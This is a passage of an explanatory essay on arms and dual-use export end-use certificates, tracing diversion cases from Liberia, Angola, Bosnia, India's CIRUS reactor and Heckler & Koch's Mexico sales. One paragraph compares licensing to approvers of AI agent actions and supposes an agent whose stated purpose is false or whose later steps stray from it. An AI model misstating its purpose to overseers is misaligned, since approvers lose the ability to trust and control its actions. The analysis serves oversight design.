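# What export-control end-use certificates show about trusting an AI agent's stated purpose

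## How a buyer's declaration enters an export decision

An end-use certificate is a signed statement of who will use exported goods and for what, often with a promise not to pass them on. Governments ask for one before they let a company export weapons or dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The licensing authority, the government office that grants or refuses permission to export, uses the certificate to judge the risk of diversion, which happens when goods go to a user or use that the exporting state did not authorize. Official papers also call the certificate an end-user certificate, end-user statement or end-user undertaking, depending on the country and on who signs.

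The authority needs the buyer's account because it has little other evidence. It must decide before the goods leave, and they would be used later, at a factory or a barracks in another country.

### One sale from order to delivery

Suppose a British company makes pressure gauges that suit both semiconductor plants and uranium enrichment. A factory abroad wants twenty of them, and a broker arranges the sale. The gauges are on a control list, so the company needs a license to export them. For the ordinary license, which covers a single sale, it must first get a declaration from the factory.

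The UK government's *End-user and stockist undertaking form (EUU) guidance* (2025) sets out the mechanics. The factory fills in the form, and someone with authority to sign for the factory signs and dates it. The form goes back to the exporter, who must submit it with the license application within six months of the signature. Every entry has to match the application. A scanned image of a signature is acceptable. The declaration therefore reaches the authority through the company that hopes to make the sale. (Sweden, which has its own form, routes a signed copy through its embassy in the buyer's country.)

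The licensing authority is the first official body to rely on what the factory wrote. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says officials should confirm that the document is real, test the information in it, and compare it with their own records, sanctions lists, reports from other governments and open sources. It is hard to establish how often they do all this. The Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008), a review of the leading exporting states, found that individual licensing officials had wide discretion over how closely to look, and that most governments published very little about their practice.

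If the authority grants the license, customs officers at the border check the shipment against it. They rely indirectly on the factory's declaration, because the license is based on it. A country the goods pass through may also rely on the declaration, since some states ask for a copy before they allow transit. The gauges then go to the consignee, the first recipient abroad, which may be the factory itself or another firm, and finally to the end user.

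Of all these parties, only the factory knows what it intends to do with the gauges, and it is the one the exporting state can least easily punish. The University of Limerick (2024) warns its researchers that a breach of Irish export controls can bring a fine of up to €10 million, or three times the value of the technology, and up to five years in prison. Those penalties apply to people and institutions on the exporting side. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Introduction to End User / End Use Controls for Exports of Military-List Equipment* (2014), some states bind a foreign signer by writing the assurance into an agreement between governments or an enforceable commercial contract, while others treat it as a political or commercial commitment within a longer relationship.

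### Who vouches for each document

The gauges went to a private company. If the buyer had been an army or a police force, the exporter would usually have needed a government-issued certificate. Bromley and Griffiths (2010), in *End-User Certificates*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), say that such a certificate identifies at least the goods, the destination country and the end user. A senior official normally signs it. The body that certifies the purpose then belongs to the same government as the body that wants the weapons.

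A private end-use statement offers weaker assurance because a company is vouching for its own intentions. The company's government is usually expected to stamp and sign the statement too, which shows the exporting state that the authorities know of the import and approve. Domit and colleagues note that governments do not always do this.

The government of the buyer's country issues an import license for its own purposes. The license permits the buyer to bring in a given quantity of a given item, and for arms it is a public safety measure. It includes no promise about how the item will later be used. An exporting state also cannot count on the buyer having an import license. In a 2005 survey of the 25 countries then in the EU, 22 issued them for all controlled items, Britain and the Netherlands issued them only in some situations, and Sweden issued none.

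An import certificate adds a trusted third party, usually the buyer's government but sometimes a body such as a chamber of commerce, which certifies that the end user intends to import a stated quantity of a stated item. CoCom, the Western states' Cold War committee on export controls, created a standard version in the 1950s, and many states kept issuing it after CoCom dissolved in 1994. The third party's certification can be unreliable. In 2005 an exporter's application to the Bosnian authorities included a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 assault rifles, among other arms. According to figures that Bromley and Griffiths collected, 4,272 rifles went to Switzerland, while nearly 12,000 went to Iraqi government forces on the basis of Swiss import certificates.

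The delivery verification certificate comes last. Authorities in the buyer's country issue it to confirm that the shipment arrived. It is the only one of these documents that records an event rather than an intention or a permission, but it does not show what happened to the goods after they arrived.

### What a certificate should contain

Three international bodies have published detailed recommendations on certificates: the EU, the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports through non-binding guidelines) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body. Bromley and Griffiths compared the three sets of recommendations for government-issued certificates as of 2010.

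| Element | Status | EU | Wassenaar | OSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of exporter and end user | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract or order number, with date | Essential | No | No | Yes |
| Country of final destination | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the goods, or a reference to the contract | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity or value | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
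| Signature, name and position of the end user's representative | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of issue | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of the end use | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promise not to use the goods for any other purpose, where appropriate | Essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on re-export | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Details of intermediaries, where appropriate | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
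| Promise to supply a delivery verification on request | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance that the goods will stay at the end user's premises, or that only the end user will use them | Optional | No | Yes | No |
| Consent to on-site inspection | Optional | No | Yes | No |
| Promise to re-export only with permission from the importer's own licensing authority | Optional | No | Yes | No |
| Promise not to move the goods elsewhere within the importing country | Optional | No | Yes | No |

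A buyer can supply everything listed as essential from its own office. Consent to on-site inspection, which would let the exporting state check the buyer's claims in person, was optional, and only the Wassenaar Arrangement recommended it.

The definition of the end user also has a gap. The recommendations treat a firm that resells goods on its local market as the end user, so a certificate can be complete before anyone knows who will use the goods. The British form has a separate section for this case, which stockists (firms that hold goods for resale) fill in when they have no confirmed orders.

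Real documents have often lacked even the items on the essential list. In 2019, Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-use documents from 15 countries. Domit and colleagues report that only 35 clearly named an exporting company, 14 gave the exporter's full address, and fewer than half had a clear contract or order number. All 75 came from inquiries into diverted arms, so the figures cannot show how common such gaps are among certificates in general, or whether the gaps caused the diversion. They do suggest that licensing authorities sometimes accept certificates with basic entries missing.

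### How the rules have changed since 2010

For small arms, light weapons and their ammunition, the EU has made much of the list mandatory. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/38* (2021), in force since the end of that year, requires member states to have a thoroughly checked certificate or other appropriate documentation, signed by the end user, before they authorize an export. The restriction on re-export, once optional, is now compulsory and takes one of three forms: no re-export at all, re-export only to listed countries, or re-export only with prior written approval. The same limits cover a change of custody inside the importing country.

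The rules on inspection have changed much less. The 2021 decision allows, but does not require, a member state to ask the end user to accept visits after delivery. The Council of the EU's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), which covers military exports in general, now lists consent to on-site checks among the items a state may request at its discretion, though any visit needs the importing state's agreement. Such consent is still optional in the current version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, *End-User Assurances Commonly Used* (2022). Two of the three bodies therefore recommend it today, compared with one in 2010, and neither treats it as essential. Practice may be ahead of the guidelines, since Domit and colleagues find that more exporting states now include some form of cooperation after delivery in their certificates and agreements.

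The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, binds the states that join it but leaves them considerable choice. Article 11 obliges every member involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. For the exporting state, these can include examining the parties, requiring certificates or assurances, and refusing the export. A state that detects diversion must take appropriate measures, but if new information emerges after a license is granted, the treaty only encourages the exporting state to reassess. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* criticizes this as a weakness, particularly for contracts that run over several years.

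Nearly all of the treaty's members nonetheless say they use certificates. Of the 70 states whose first implementation reports are public, at least 61 reported using end-use documents, and 52 said they provide them to exporting states on request. The reports give little detail about what the documents contain or how officials check them.

### Four questions behind one signature

A signed and complete certificate bears on four separate questions, and good evidence on one of them may be worthless for another.

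Authentication means confirming that a certificate comes from the body named on it and that nobody has altered it. Officials can compare the stamp and signature with known examples or ask the issuing ministry. Under the EU rule for small arms, a member state must not issue the license if it cannot verify the certificate's authenticity, though states decide when it is necessary to check the signature.

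The signer may also be a real ministry employee who has no authority to commit the ministry to anything. The Council of the EU's 2021 decision lists checking the signature and checking the signer's capacity to make commitments as separate steps. The difficulty is partly clerical, because an official in one country may not know who is entitled to sign in another. Domit and colleagues propose that treaty members share the names of officials who may sign and certify these documents, which would help.

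Neither check shows whether the stated purpose is true. In 2008 the Small Arms Survey reported that a trafficker could buy a blank certificate from a corrupt official for as little as $200, with the real signatures and stamps already on it, and that some sellers would also vouch for the paper if anyone called. To find out whether the stated purpose is true now, an authority needs facts from outside the document: what the buyer does, whether the quantity fits that work, and what it has ordered before. For military exports, the Council of the EU's current *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) allows licenses only on "reliable prior knowledge of end use", and a checked certificate is the general means of obtaining it. A signature falls well short of that knowledge, and I think most of the trouble in this system comes from that gap.

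Nobody can check at signing whether the stated purpose will stay true, because there is no fact to check yet, and even an honest signer can be wrong about it. Project Ploughshares gives the example of an army that receives arms for training and later uses them in security operations, so the end use changes although the end user does not. These undertakings usually have no expiry date and hold for as long as the equipment is usable, which for a rifle may mean decades and several governments. The best evidence available beforehand is the buyer's record. Belgium, for instance, reported that it considers whether a recipient has respected earlier limits on re-export. After delivery, someone has to check in person how the equipment is being used.

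The same questions arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. Before an agent sends a payment or deletes files, an approver (a person, a rule or another program) may have to decide whether to allow the action, and in some schemes the agent first states the action's purpose. Much like the licensing authority, the approver then has a request and a purpose stated by the requester, and must decide before the consequences occur. Software can often easily confirm that the statement came from that agent. The approver needs other evidence to establish that the agent had the user's authority, that the stated purpose is the real one, and that the agent's later steps will keep to it.

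## Certificates that were false when signed

Many diverted weapons left the exporting country on certificates that were already false when signed. A trafficker can forge the document, get a real one from an official who knows the goods are going elsewhere, or name a real company that will never use them. UN investigators and SIPRI researchers documented all three methods in arms deals between the mid-1990s and 2005. The method affects which checks work, because a phone call can expose a forgery but will only confirm a genuine certificate from a corrupt official.

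### Forged papers from Guinea

The UN put Liberia under an arms embargo in 1992. Charles Taylor's government was still buying weapons in 2000 and 2001, often from eastern Europe and through brokers who told the exporting countries that the buyer was neighboring Guinea. A UN panel of experts traced the deals and reported in October 2001. Nicholson (2001) reported in *Joy Slovakia linked with illegal arms to Africa* that every arms shipment the panel studied involved a Guinean company called Pecos.

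Pecos claimed to buy weapons for Guinea's defense ministry, but the panel concluded that it was a front company. Human Rights Watch's *Illegal Dealings* says it regularly supplied false certificates for Liberian purchases. The panel identified Peter Jusko, a Slovak arms dealer, as the man behind it. Another dealer told the panel that a certificate from Jusko took 24 hours and cost $50,000. Jusko denied knowing anything about the certificates and blamed a Russian partner and the network of Viktor Bout, a Russian arms trafficker with his own air cargo companies.

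An Egyptian broker supplied more than 2,000 Slovak assault rifles to Uganda. Ugandan officials found that one consignment did not match the contract, and the broker agreed to take it back. According to *Brokering and Arms Diversion*, he then resold the rifles to a Guinean company without Uganda's knowledge, using a Guinean certificate that both the company and Guinea's government later called a forgery. Bout flew them from Entebbe to Liberia for Taylor's forces. Human Rights Watch puts the delivery at 1,000 rifles in November 2000, a few weeks after Uganda had imported them, and reports that the traffickers tried to send another 1,250 small arms from Uganda. Uganda really had ordered and received the rifles from Slovakia, and the deception began later, when the broker resold the consignment he had agreed to take back.

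Nobody caught the deal by examining the certificate. A shipment had been seized by 20 December 2000, when the US State Department sent Kampala a cable, *Liberia Sanctions Violations* (2000), with "seized arms shipment in Uganda" in its subject line. This was probably the second consignment, though it is unclear what prompted the seizure. The UN panel then reconstructed the arms flights from related paperwork. In the record of the UN Security Council's *4405th meeting* (2001), the panel's chairman lists contracts, overflight requests, flight plans, cargo manifests, insurance documents and pilots' logbooks. Collecting these took six months and visits to 36 countries.

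The exporters had skipped the easiest of the four questions behind a signature, which is whether the certificate came from the body named on it. A letter to Guinea's defense ministry could have answered it. The panel thought that Pecos might not have lasted if any exporting country had tried to verify that Guinea was the real end user. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) says that exporting governments almost never checked such documents. It suggests that they needed the hard currency, that asking questions could lose them a sale, and that they could say the export had been legal if the arms later turned up in an embargoed country.

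The practice continued after it was exposed. Between June and August 2002, Yugoslav authorities allowed the export of 200 tons of surplus small arms and ammunition that they believed were going to Nigeria's defense ministry. Six flights took the cargo to Monrovia, and Nigeria confirmed that the certificates were forged. The brokers had prepared a second set of papers for the transport agent that listed Liberia as the destination and described the weapons as mine drilling equipment, so comparing the two sets would have revealed the fraud.

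The Pecos network also moved helicopters, in a case where nobody checked the signer's authority. In 2000 Rashid Urazmatov, a Kyrgyz general and military attaché in Moscow, contracted with LOT, a state-owned Slovak repair company, to overhaul two Mi-24 gunships. He was a real official, but his authorization to negotiate was false. Kyrgyzstan's defense ministry later said that it knew of no repair contract and had sold both aircraft to Pecos. Asking the ministry would have revealed this, but LOT relied on the Slovak defense officials who had introduced the general, and they assumed he was acting for his government. Slovak law didn't require a certificate, because it exempted repairs from licensing.

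The first helicopter left in August 2000, and the UN panel strongly suspected that it went to Liberia. Slovak customs stopped the second in February 2001, after a tip-off. By then aviation officials had examined the flight properly. The airline asking to land was licensed only for passengers, a second airline soon applied to make the same trip with the same cargo plane, and their insurance papers did not match. The same plane had collected the first helicopter without any trouble, but this time somebody had given the officials a reason to read the file.

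There is some evidence that checking a certificate with its supposed issuer works. In 1995 and 1996 brokers offered several exporting countries forged certificates in Zambia's name, probably on behalf of UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under a UN arms embargo. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) describes how Ukraine stopped its sale and how Russian officials became suspicious of an order for anti-aircraft missiles, investigated and canceled it. Zambia, which had nothing to do with the forgeries, opened an inquiry when the suppliers' attempts to verify the certificates alerted it. Bulgaria also reported canceling its sale, but the panel had unconfirmed information that the ammunition reached UNITA anyway and that Bulgarian officials had reason to doubt the papers.

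### Certificates from presidents

UNITA also had real certificates. According to the UN Security Council's panel, President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire supplied them to UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in return for diamonds and cash. Savimbi passed them to his representative in Zaire, known as Karriça, who gave them to a Lebanese broker. The broker used them to buy the weapons. This lasted until Mobutu's overthrow in May 1997.

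An exporter who telephoned Kinshasa would have learned that the certificates were genuine, and they came from the president's office, which had enough authority to satisfy any licensing official. But nobody established whether Zaire wanted the weapons for itself. That can be harder to check, though in one case there was evidence in Bulgaria. In 1996 Bulgaria trained 40 men on an anti-aircraft missile system, believing them to be Zairian specialists. General Jacinto Bandua, a defector who had run UNITA's procurement, told the panel that UNITA's trainees went abroad posing as Zairians. The men's language could have raised doubts, because Zaire's official language was French and UNITA's men spoke Portuguese.

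Savimbi had begun looking for a second source of certificates in 1993. His envoy told President Gnassingbé Eyadema of Togo that UNITA needed credible end-user certificates, which Togo could provide. The envoy later testified that Eyadema agreed and normally took 20 percent of the arms that came in, or the equivalent in cash. The panel concluded in March 2000 that Eyadema had become UNITA's main supplier of certificates after Mobutu fell.

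Togo rejected the findings. Its representative at the UN called the report "rumor, hearsay", according to a news article archived by the Global Policy Forum, and more than a dozen countries questioned how heavily the panel had relied on UNITA defectors who had since joined the Angolan army. The panel answered that the defectors had corroborated evidence gathered elsewhere. It had also required itself to have direct evidence, confirmed by at least two other credible sources, before accusing political leaders.

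The objection was partly right. A follow-up team collected original signatures and seals in Togo and Burkina Faso and compared them with the certificates on file in Bulgaria and Romania. The UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) gives the results, which considerably change the conclusions about Togo.

| Country named on the certificate | Forged or real | What happened |
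|---|---|---|
| Zaire, until May 1997 | Real, supplied by Mobutu, according to the panel | UNITA's broker bought arms with them |
| Zambia, 1995–96 | Forged, with no known Zambian involvement | Ukraine and Russia stopped the sales; Bulgaria's account is in doubt |
| Togo, one certificate of July 1997 | Real, signed by the army chief of staff, who gave it to Karriça | It never surfaced among the arms suppliers |
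| Togo, 18 certificates held in Bulgaria | Forged | Suppliers filled nine of them wholly or partly |
| Togo, two certificates held in Romania | Forged | Suppliers filled both |
| Burkina Faso, certificates held in Romania | Real, although the government and the named signer denied issuing them | The arms went elsewhere; the team could not establish where |

The Togolese certificates used to buy weapons were forgeries. Togo admitted to issuing just one certificate, and the investigators believed the forgers had used it as their model, because the 18 in Bulgaria had the same officer's signature and began to appear in the same month. The investigators still held Togo responsible because, in their view, none of this could have happened without the consent or complicity of its authorities.

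The sales through Bulgaria in 1997 and 1998 came to about $14 million and included 100 portable anti-aircraft missiles and about 14 million rifle and machine-gun cartridges. The investigators accepted that Bulgarian officials had believed the certificates. They were easy to believe because a certificate from Togo or Burkina Faso was an ordinary letter on official paper, with a seal, a coat of arms and a signature, and eastern European officials did not know what a genuine one looked like.

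They could have asked the Togolese defense ministry, but the officer whose signature was on the forgeries had himself given UNITA a real certificate, so the ministry's answer might not have been reliable. A better check was to compare the certificates with the flight plans. The certificates were for Togo, in West Africa, but of the 38 flights that carried the weapons out of the Bulgarian airport of Burgas, the investigators found only one that passed through Lomé, the Togolese capital. Most of the others headed for east and central Africa by way of Nairobi and Khartoum, with declared final destinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Tanzania. An official who made this comparison could have stopped the trade in its first weeks. The payments were also odd, since a company registered in Gibraltar paid every invoice.

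A case from the Liberian embargo shows most clearly how little authentication achieves when the signer is dishonest. In July 2000 Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to Côte d'Ivoire. The head of state, General Robert Gueï, had signed the certificate. Ukraine said it had taken steps to authenticate the document, and it sent a representative to accompany the flight, which is far more than most exporters did at the time. After delivery, most of the cargo was loaded onto another plane and flown to Liberia. Human Rights Watch reports that Gueï was part of the scheme. Ukraine had checked the document and the outward journey, but the lie was about what Côte d'Ivoire would do with the ammunition. An inspection of the Ivorian depot a few days later would have found most of it gone, but by then only the next shipment could have been stopped.

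### Real companies as cover

In the Bosnian sales of 2005, respectable governments issued the import papers, and both the papers and the companies named on them were real. Early that year, exporters applied to ship surplus weapons to Britain and Switzerland. They submitted the documents to the Bosnian authorities and to EUFOR Althea, the EU's military force in the country. The private firms supplied their own end-use statements.

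The British licenses covered more than 100,000 Kalashnikov-type rifles, along with rocket launchers and mortars. Bromley and Griffiths report that at least 78,000 rifles arrived in Britain and that at least one shipment went to Iraqi government forces instead. British import law dated from the start of the Second World War, when anyone with an arms import license was almost certainly buying for the British government. By 2005 a license was much weaker evidence of who was buying. Customs officers said they checked every commercial import of firearms, but for a regular shipper the check could be limited to reading the documents.

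The Swiss certificate covered 30,000 rifles, more than 3,000 machine guns and sniper rifles, and 59 million rounds of ammunition. Only 4,272 of the 30,000 rifles are known to have reached Switzerland. By EUFOR's count, about 25 million rounds went to Iraq along with the diverted rifles. Nearly 14,000 rifles are unaccounted for, and they may never have left Bosnia, since an import certificate sets an upper limit and does not record a sale. Roughly three in four of the rifles known to have moved went to Iraq.

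The Swiss broker denies any involvement in the shipments to Iraq and says somebody else used the documents without his knowledge. He canceled his import license in August 2005, after the last shipment to Iraq had gone and the legal deadline for canceling had passed. Swiss authorities opened an investigation in late 2007.

If the broker is telling the truth, nobody checked whether the person presenting the papers had any right to them, which a call to the broker's office would have settled. If he is not, the authorities failed to check whether the goods were really for Switzerland. The Swiss government's certificate looked like independent confirmation that they were, but it was weak evidence because it mostly recorded the importer's own promise to bring the goods in.

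On either account, officials in Bosnia could have caught the diversion with a simple check. Swiss law required the importer to send customs receipts to the authorities in Bern as proof that the goods had entered the country. The weapons left Bosnia in several loads, so officials could have held each load until Bern confirmed that the previous one had arrived. They would have noticed the problem after the first diverted load.

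The weapons went to a government's armed forces, unlike those supplied to Taylor and Savimbi. Bosnia might well have approved the sale if the application had named Iraq as the destination. Because the stated destination was false, the licensing authority never decided whether to allow a sale to Iraq.

### One certificate, several sales

A dishonest buyer can reuse a false certificate for several deals if it is vague enough. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce two specimens, both of uncertain origin. One, from 2005, purports to come from the Ministry of Security of Equatorial Guinea. It has no exporter's name and hardly any details of the end user. The other purports to come from the government of Chad. It has no exporter's name, exporting country or government seal, and the space for its individual number is blank. It does not name a broker either, so anybody could present it.

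Suppose the Chadian certificate were genuine and covered 1,000 rifles. A broker could use it to get a license for all 1,000 in one country, while a partner used a copy to do the same in another. If each licensing authority asked the ministry in Chad whether it had issued the certificate, the ministry would say yes to both. The two licenses would then cover 2,000 rifles, twice the number on the certificate. Confirming that the certificate is genuine would not reveal the problem. The authorities would also have to ask whether its statement was still true, since another supplier might already have provided the rifles.

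Naming the exporter on the certificate partly prevents reuse. An official in Bulgaria who sees a Romanian company on it knows that it was issued for a different sale. A serial number works better if the issuing ministry keeps a register and crosses out each number once an exporter has used it. A second authority that calls the ministry will then learn that the certificate has already been used. This costs almost nothing, but it depends on the ministry's clerk being honest.

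The researchers present both specimens as papers that would make it possible to sell arms twice on one certificate, not as proof that anyone did. They include a third, in the name of Tanzania, to show that better paperwork is not enough. It named the exporter and the intermediary and gave full contact details for the end user, but a different intermediary submitted it with an export application. The law of the exporting state did not forbid this. The authority had both intermediaries' names and needed only to compare them to see the mismatch.

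Sweden prints its own end-use certificate form on banknote paper, which makes it harder to forge, and the form is of little use to a broker applying in another country. But a customer who intends to pass the weapons on can still sign it.

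## Promises broken or reinterpreted after delivery

Other declarations carried the real buyer's genuine signature and failed only after the goods had arrived. These failures look alike to the exporting state, because the goods have ended up with the wrong people or been put to the wrong use, but their causes differ. The buyer may have meant what it signed and changed its plans later, or the buyer and exporter may have read the same words differently. The buyer may also have never intended to keep its promise, in which case the declaration was false from the first day, even if nobody noticed for years.

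The checks that could have helped depend on whether the buyer's declaration was false when signed or broken later. Checks before the export could in principle expose a false declaration, for example by finding a private understanding about where the goods will really go. A declaration that was broken later was true when the buyer signed it, so there was no falsehood to find at that point.

### "Peaceful purposes" and India's reactor

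On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, as part of an aid program. Canada would pay the outside costs of designing, building and installing it, and India would provide the site, local labor and materials. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, India was to use the reactor for "peaceful purposes only".

CIRUS needed heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and the United States sold India 21 tons of it. The contract restricted the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a set of State Department briefing papers. (The papers date the contract to 1956 in one place and 1960 in another.) Neither condition mentioned explosives, a serious omission because such a reactor produces plutonium,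 which can be used in a bomb.

The terms for the fuel were no stricter. A Canadian letter covered the plutonium from 100 Canadian fuel elements. In a record published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, an American official who had seen the letter concluded that it left the Canadians with no safeguards. Once the reactor was running, there would be no way to tell which plutonium had come from which elements.

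India took "peaceful" to describe the purpose of an explosion, so it considered a blast to dig a canal or a reservoir allowed. Indian officials had told the Americans this before the test. The idea was less strange then than it sounds now, since a 1972 US government study raised the possibility of offering India "peaceful nuclear explosion services", although Sisco thought India very unlikely to accept.

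The United States thought "peaceful" use ruled out nuclear explosives altogether. On 16 November 1970, American diplomats gave India's Atomic Energy Commission a note making this case. They argued that any nuclear explosive could also destroy things, so developing one amounted to developing a weapon, and using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor for it would break the terms of the heavy-water sale. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned that a test would lead his government to reassess its nuclear cooperation. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, dismissed his concern as "hypothetical".

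India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert at eight in the morning on 18 May 1974. Two hours later its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called in the senior American diplomat in New Delhi. Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh described the explosion as an experiment to keep India abreast of mining and earth-moving techniques, and said India remained absolutely opposed to military uses. The American replied that his government did not believe anyone could distinguish peaceful explosions from military ones. India later admitted that the plutonium had come from CIRUS, but insisted that it had not broken its agreement with Canada. It also pointed out that the uranium used to make the plutonium was not Canadian.

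It is hard to say whether India deceived anyone. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), written on the day of the test, reviewed Indian officials' public statements and found "no dissimulation". They had said that studies were under way, and a year earlier Gandhi had spoken of studying the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives. But the Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American research institute, says India now admits that it was testing a weapon design, which makes the talk of mining much less convincing. Either way, the exporters knew by 1970 that India read the phrase differently, and by then CIRUS had been running for a decade under the old wording.

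Washington also had little leverage left. In the 1972 briefing papers, officials correctly expected the plutonium for any explosion to come from CIRUS, where India had given a guarantee but had not accepted inspections, because the Tarapur power plant and another Canadian-supplied reactor were under inspection. If India went ahead, the only penalty within the nuclear agreements likely to have much effect was to stop supplying enriched uranium to Tarapur, and India could then refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on a loan. In June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion; World Food Conference'* (1974).

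Canada suspended nuclear cooperation after the test. David Martin, a writer on Canada's nuclear trade, says it formally ended the relationship in May 1976, after talks on better safeguards failed. In January 1978, fifteen supplier governments, including Canada and the United States, announced common guidelines. *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reproduces them. Suppliers were to export listed items only if the buyer's government formally and explicitly ruled out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. The guidelines also required IAEA safeguards on the items and on certain sensitive plants that the buyer built with the transferred technology.

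When Canada and India eventually signed a new cooperation agreement, they limited it to "peaceful and non-explosive purposes", according to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The new wording removed the argument about motives, because it is fairly easy to establish that an explosion has happened, while no inspection can show that it was peaceful. The two countries have since agreed on a $2.6 billion uranium supply deal, according to The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact*.

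Better wording alone would have done little at CIRUS, though. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought that enough material for a first device could easily be diverted and passed off as scrap or processing losses. Even with a clause against explosives, the exporter would learn that the buyer had broken its promise only when the device went off, unless someone was keeping track of the plutonium.

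### Rifles in the wrong Mexican states

The German gunmaker Heckler & Koch began supplying submachine guns and assault rifles for Mexico's police in mid-2005. It sold them to a branch of the Mexican defense ministry, which resold them to the country's federal states. Germany's foreign ministry expected human rights violations in some of those states, so Mexican officials had to list on each end-use certificate the states whose police would get the weapons. Certificates normally name only the country. Germany ruled out four states, Chihuahua, Jalisco, Chiapas and Guerrero, according to *Tackling (Arms)Diversion*, an article from the Belgian peace research institute GRIP.

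The lists of Mexican states on the certificates were false, according to the judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2021). People working for Heckler & Koch prompted the Mexican authorities to issue certificates that left out the states that worried the foreign ministry. In January 2007, a team leader at the company and its sales agent planned to tell the Mexican side which states to name. In twelve cases between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and accessories worth €3,730,044 went to states that had been deliberately left off the certificates.

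The company had also applied for one license on the basis of a contract that fell through. It did not tell the authority, and then used the license to ship rifles under new contracts.

This declaration was false from the start, although it came to light as a broken promise would. There had been no plan to follow the lists, and the seller's own staff had helped to write them. As with Mobutu's certificates, a call to the ministry would only have confirmed them. Photographs from 2011 show police in Guerrero firing G36 rifles, the Heckler & Koch model at issue, at a student demonstration. An official who saw the photographs might have assumed that Mexico had changed its mind about where to send the guns.

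Published figures for the number of rifles vary. The best supported is the trial court's figure of 4,219 assault rifles, given in AP's *Germany*, a report on the 2019 verdict. DW's *Heckler & Koch's illegal arms deal with Mexico* (2019), published the day before the verdict, gives 4,686. GRIP reports more than 9,000 G36 rifles, but its figure probably includes legitimate deliveries as well, since it says nearly half of them turned up in the four prohibited states.

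On 21 February 2019, the regional court in Stuttgart convicted a former sales manager of exporting goods on fraudulently obtained permits and a former clerk of helping. It gave them suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months, acquitted three other defendants, and ordered the confiscation of about €3.7 million in proceeds. Prosecutors appealed, seeking convictions under a different law.

Germany requires two licenses for a weapon of war, one from the economics ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and one from the federal export control office under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The prosecutors argued that the defendants had exported rifles without the first license, because the rifles had gone to places the certificates did not cover. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument on 30 March 2021.

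The judges first looked at what the licenses allowed. The economics ministry's license incorporated the applicant's statement that the weapons were to remain in Mexico, and the export office's license named "various police units in Mexico" as the users. Neither license repeated the list of states. The Stuttgart court had therefore concluded that the certificates were a precondition for a license but not part of its content, and the higher court found no legal error in that, so a rifle sent to Guerrero was still a licensed export to Mexico.

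Under German administrative law, a license obtained by lying is unlawful but stays in force until the authority withdraws it. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act makes an exception and treats an export under such a license as an export without one. The War Weapons Control Act has no such provision. Prosecutors could still argue that the license should not count, but the judges said that closing the gap was up to the legislature, because a criminal court may not extend an offense by analogy.

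That left the employees guilty only of deception under the trade law, and for one order of 370 rifles, both defendants were not guilty even of that. The economics ministry had relied on the false certificate, but the law governing its license did not punish the deception. The trade law did, but it applied to the export office, which had issued its license as a routine match to the ministry's. The export office never saw the certificate, so it had not been deceived.

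After this ruling, a certificate attached to an application like these binds the exporter only indirectly. Prosecutors can charge deception if the exporter knows that the certificate is false. But if the certificate had been honest and Mexican officials had later moved the rifles to Guerrero, the exporter would have done nothing wrong under the court's reasoning, because the license covered the whole country. *Explosive Verdict in Germany*, a response by the campaign group ECCHR, called the Stuttgart judgment a "political earthquake" because the German government had until then argued that end-use declarations were part of the license.

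The effect may be narrower than that suggests. The Federal Court of Justice was reviewing one trial court's reading of particular licenses, and it relied heavily on their wording. The judges did not decide whether the obvious remedy, writing the permitted states into the license itself, would be lawful. Still, Himmelheber (2024) reports in *Mexiko-Verfahren* that the court confirmed in March 2024 that Heckler & Koch must hand over the full €3.7 million, including about €690,000 that had remained in dispute.

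### Weapons that trusted buyers passed on

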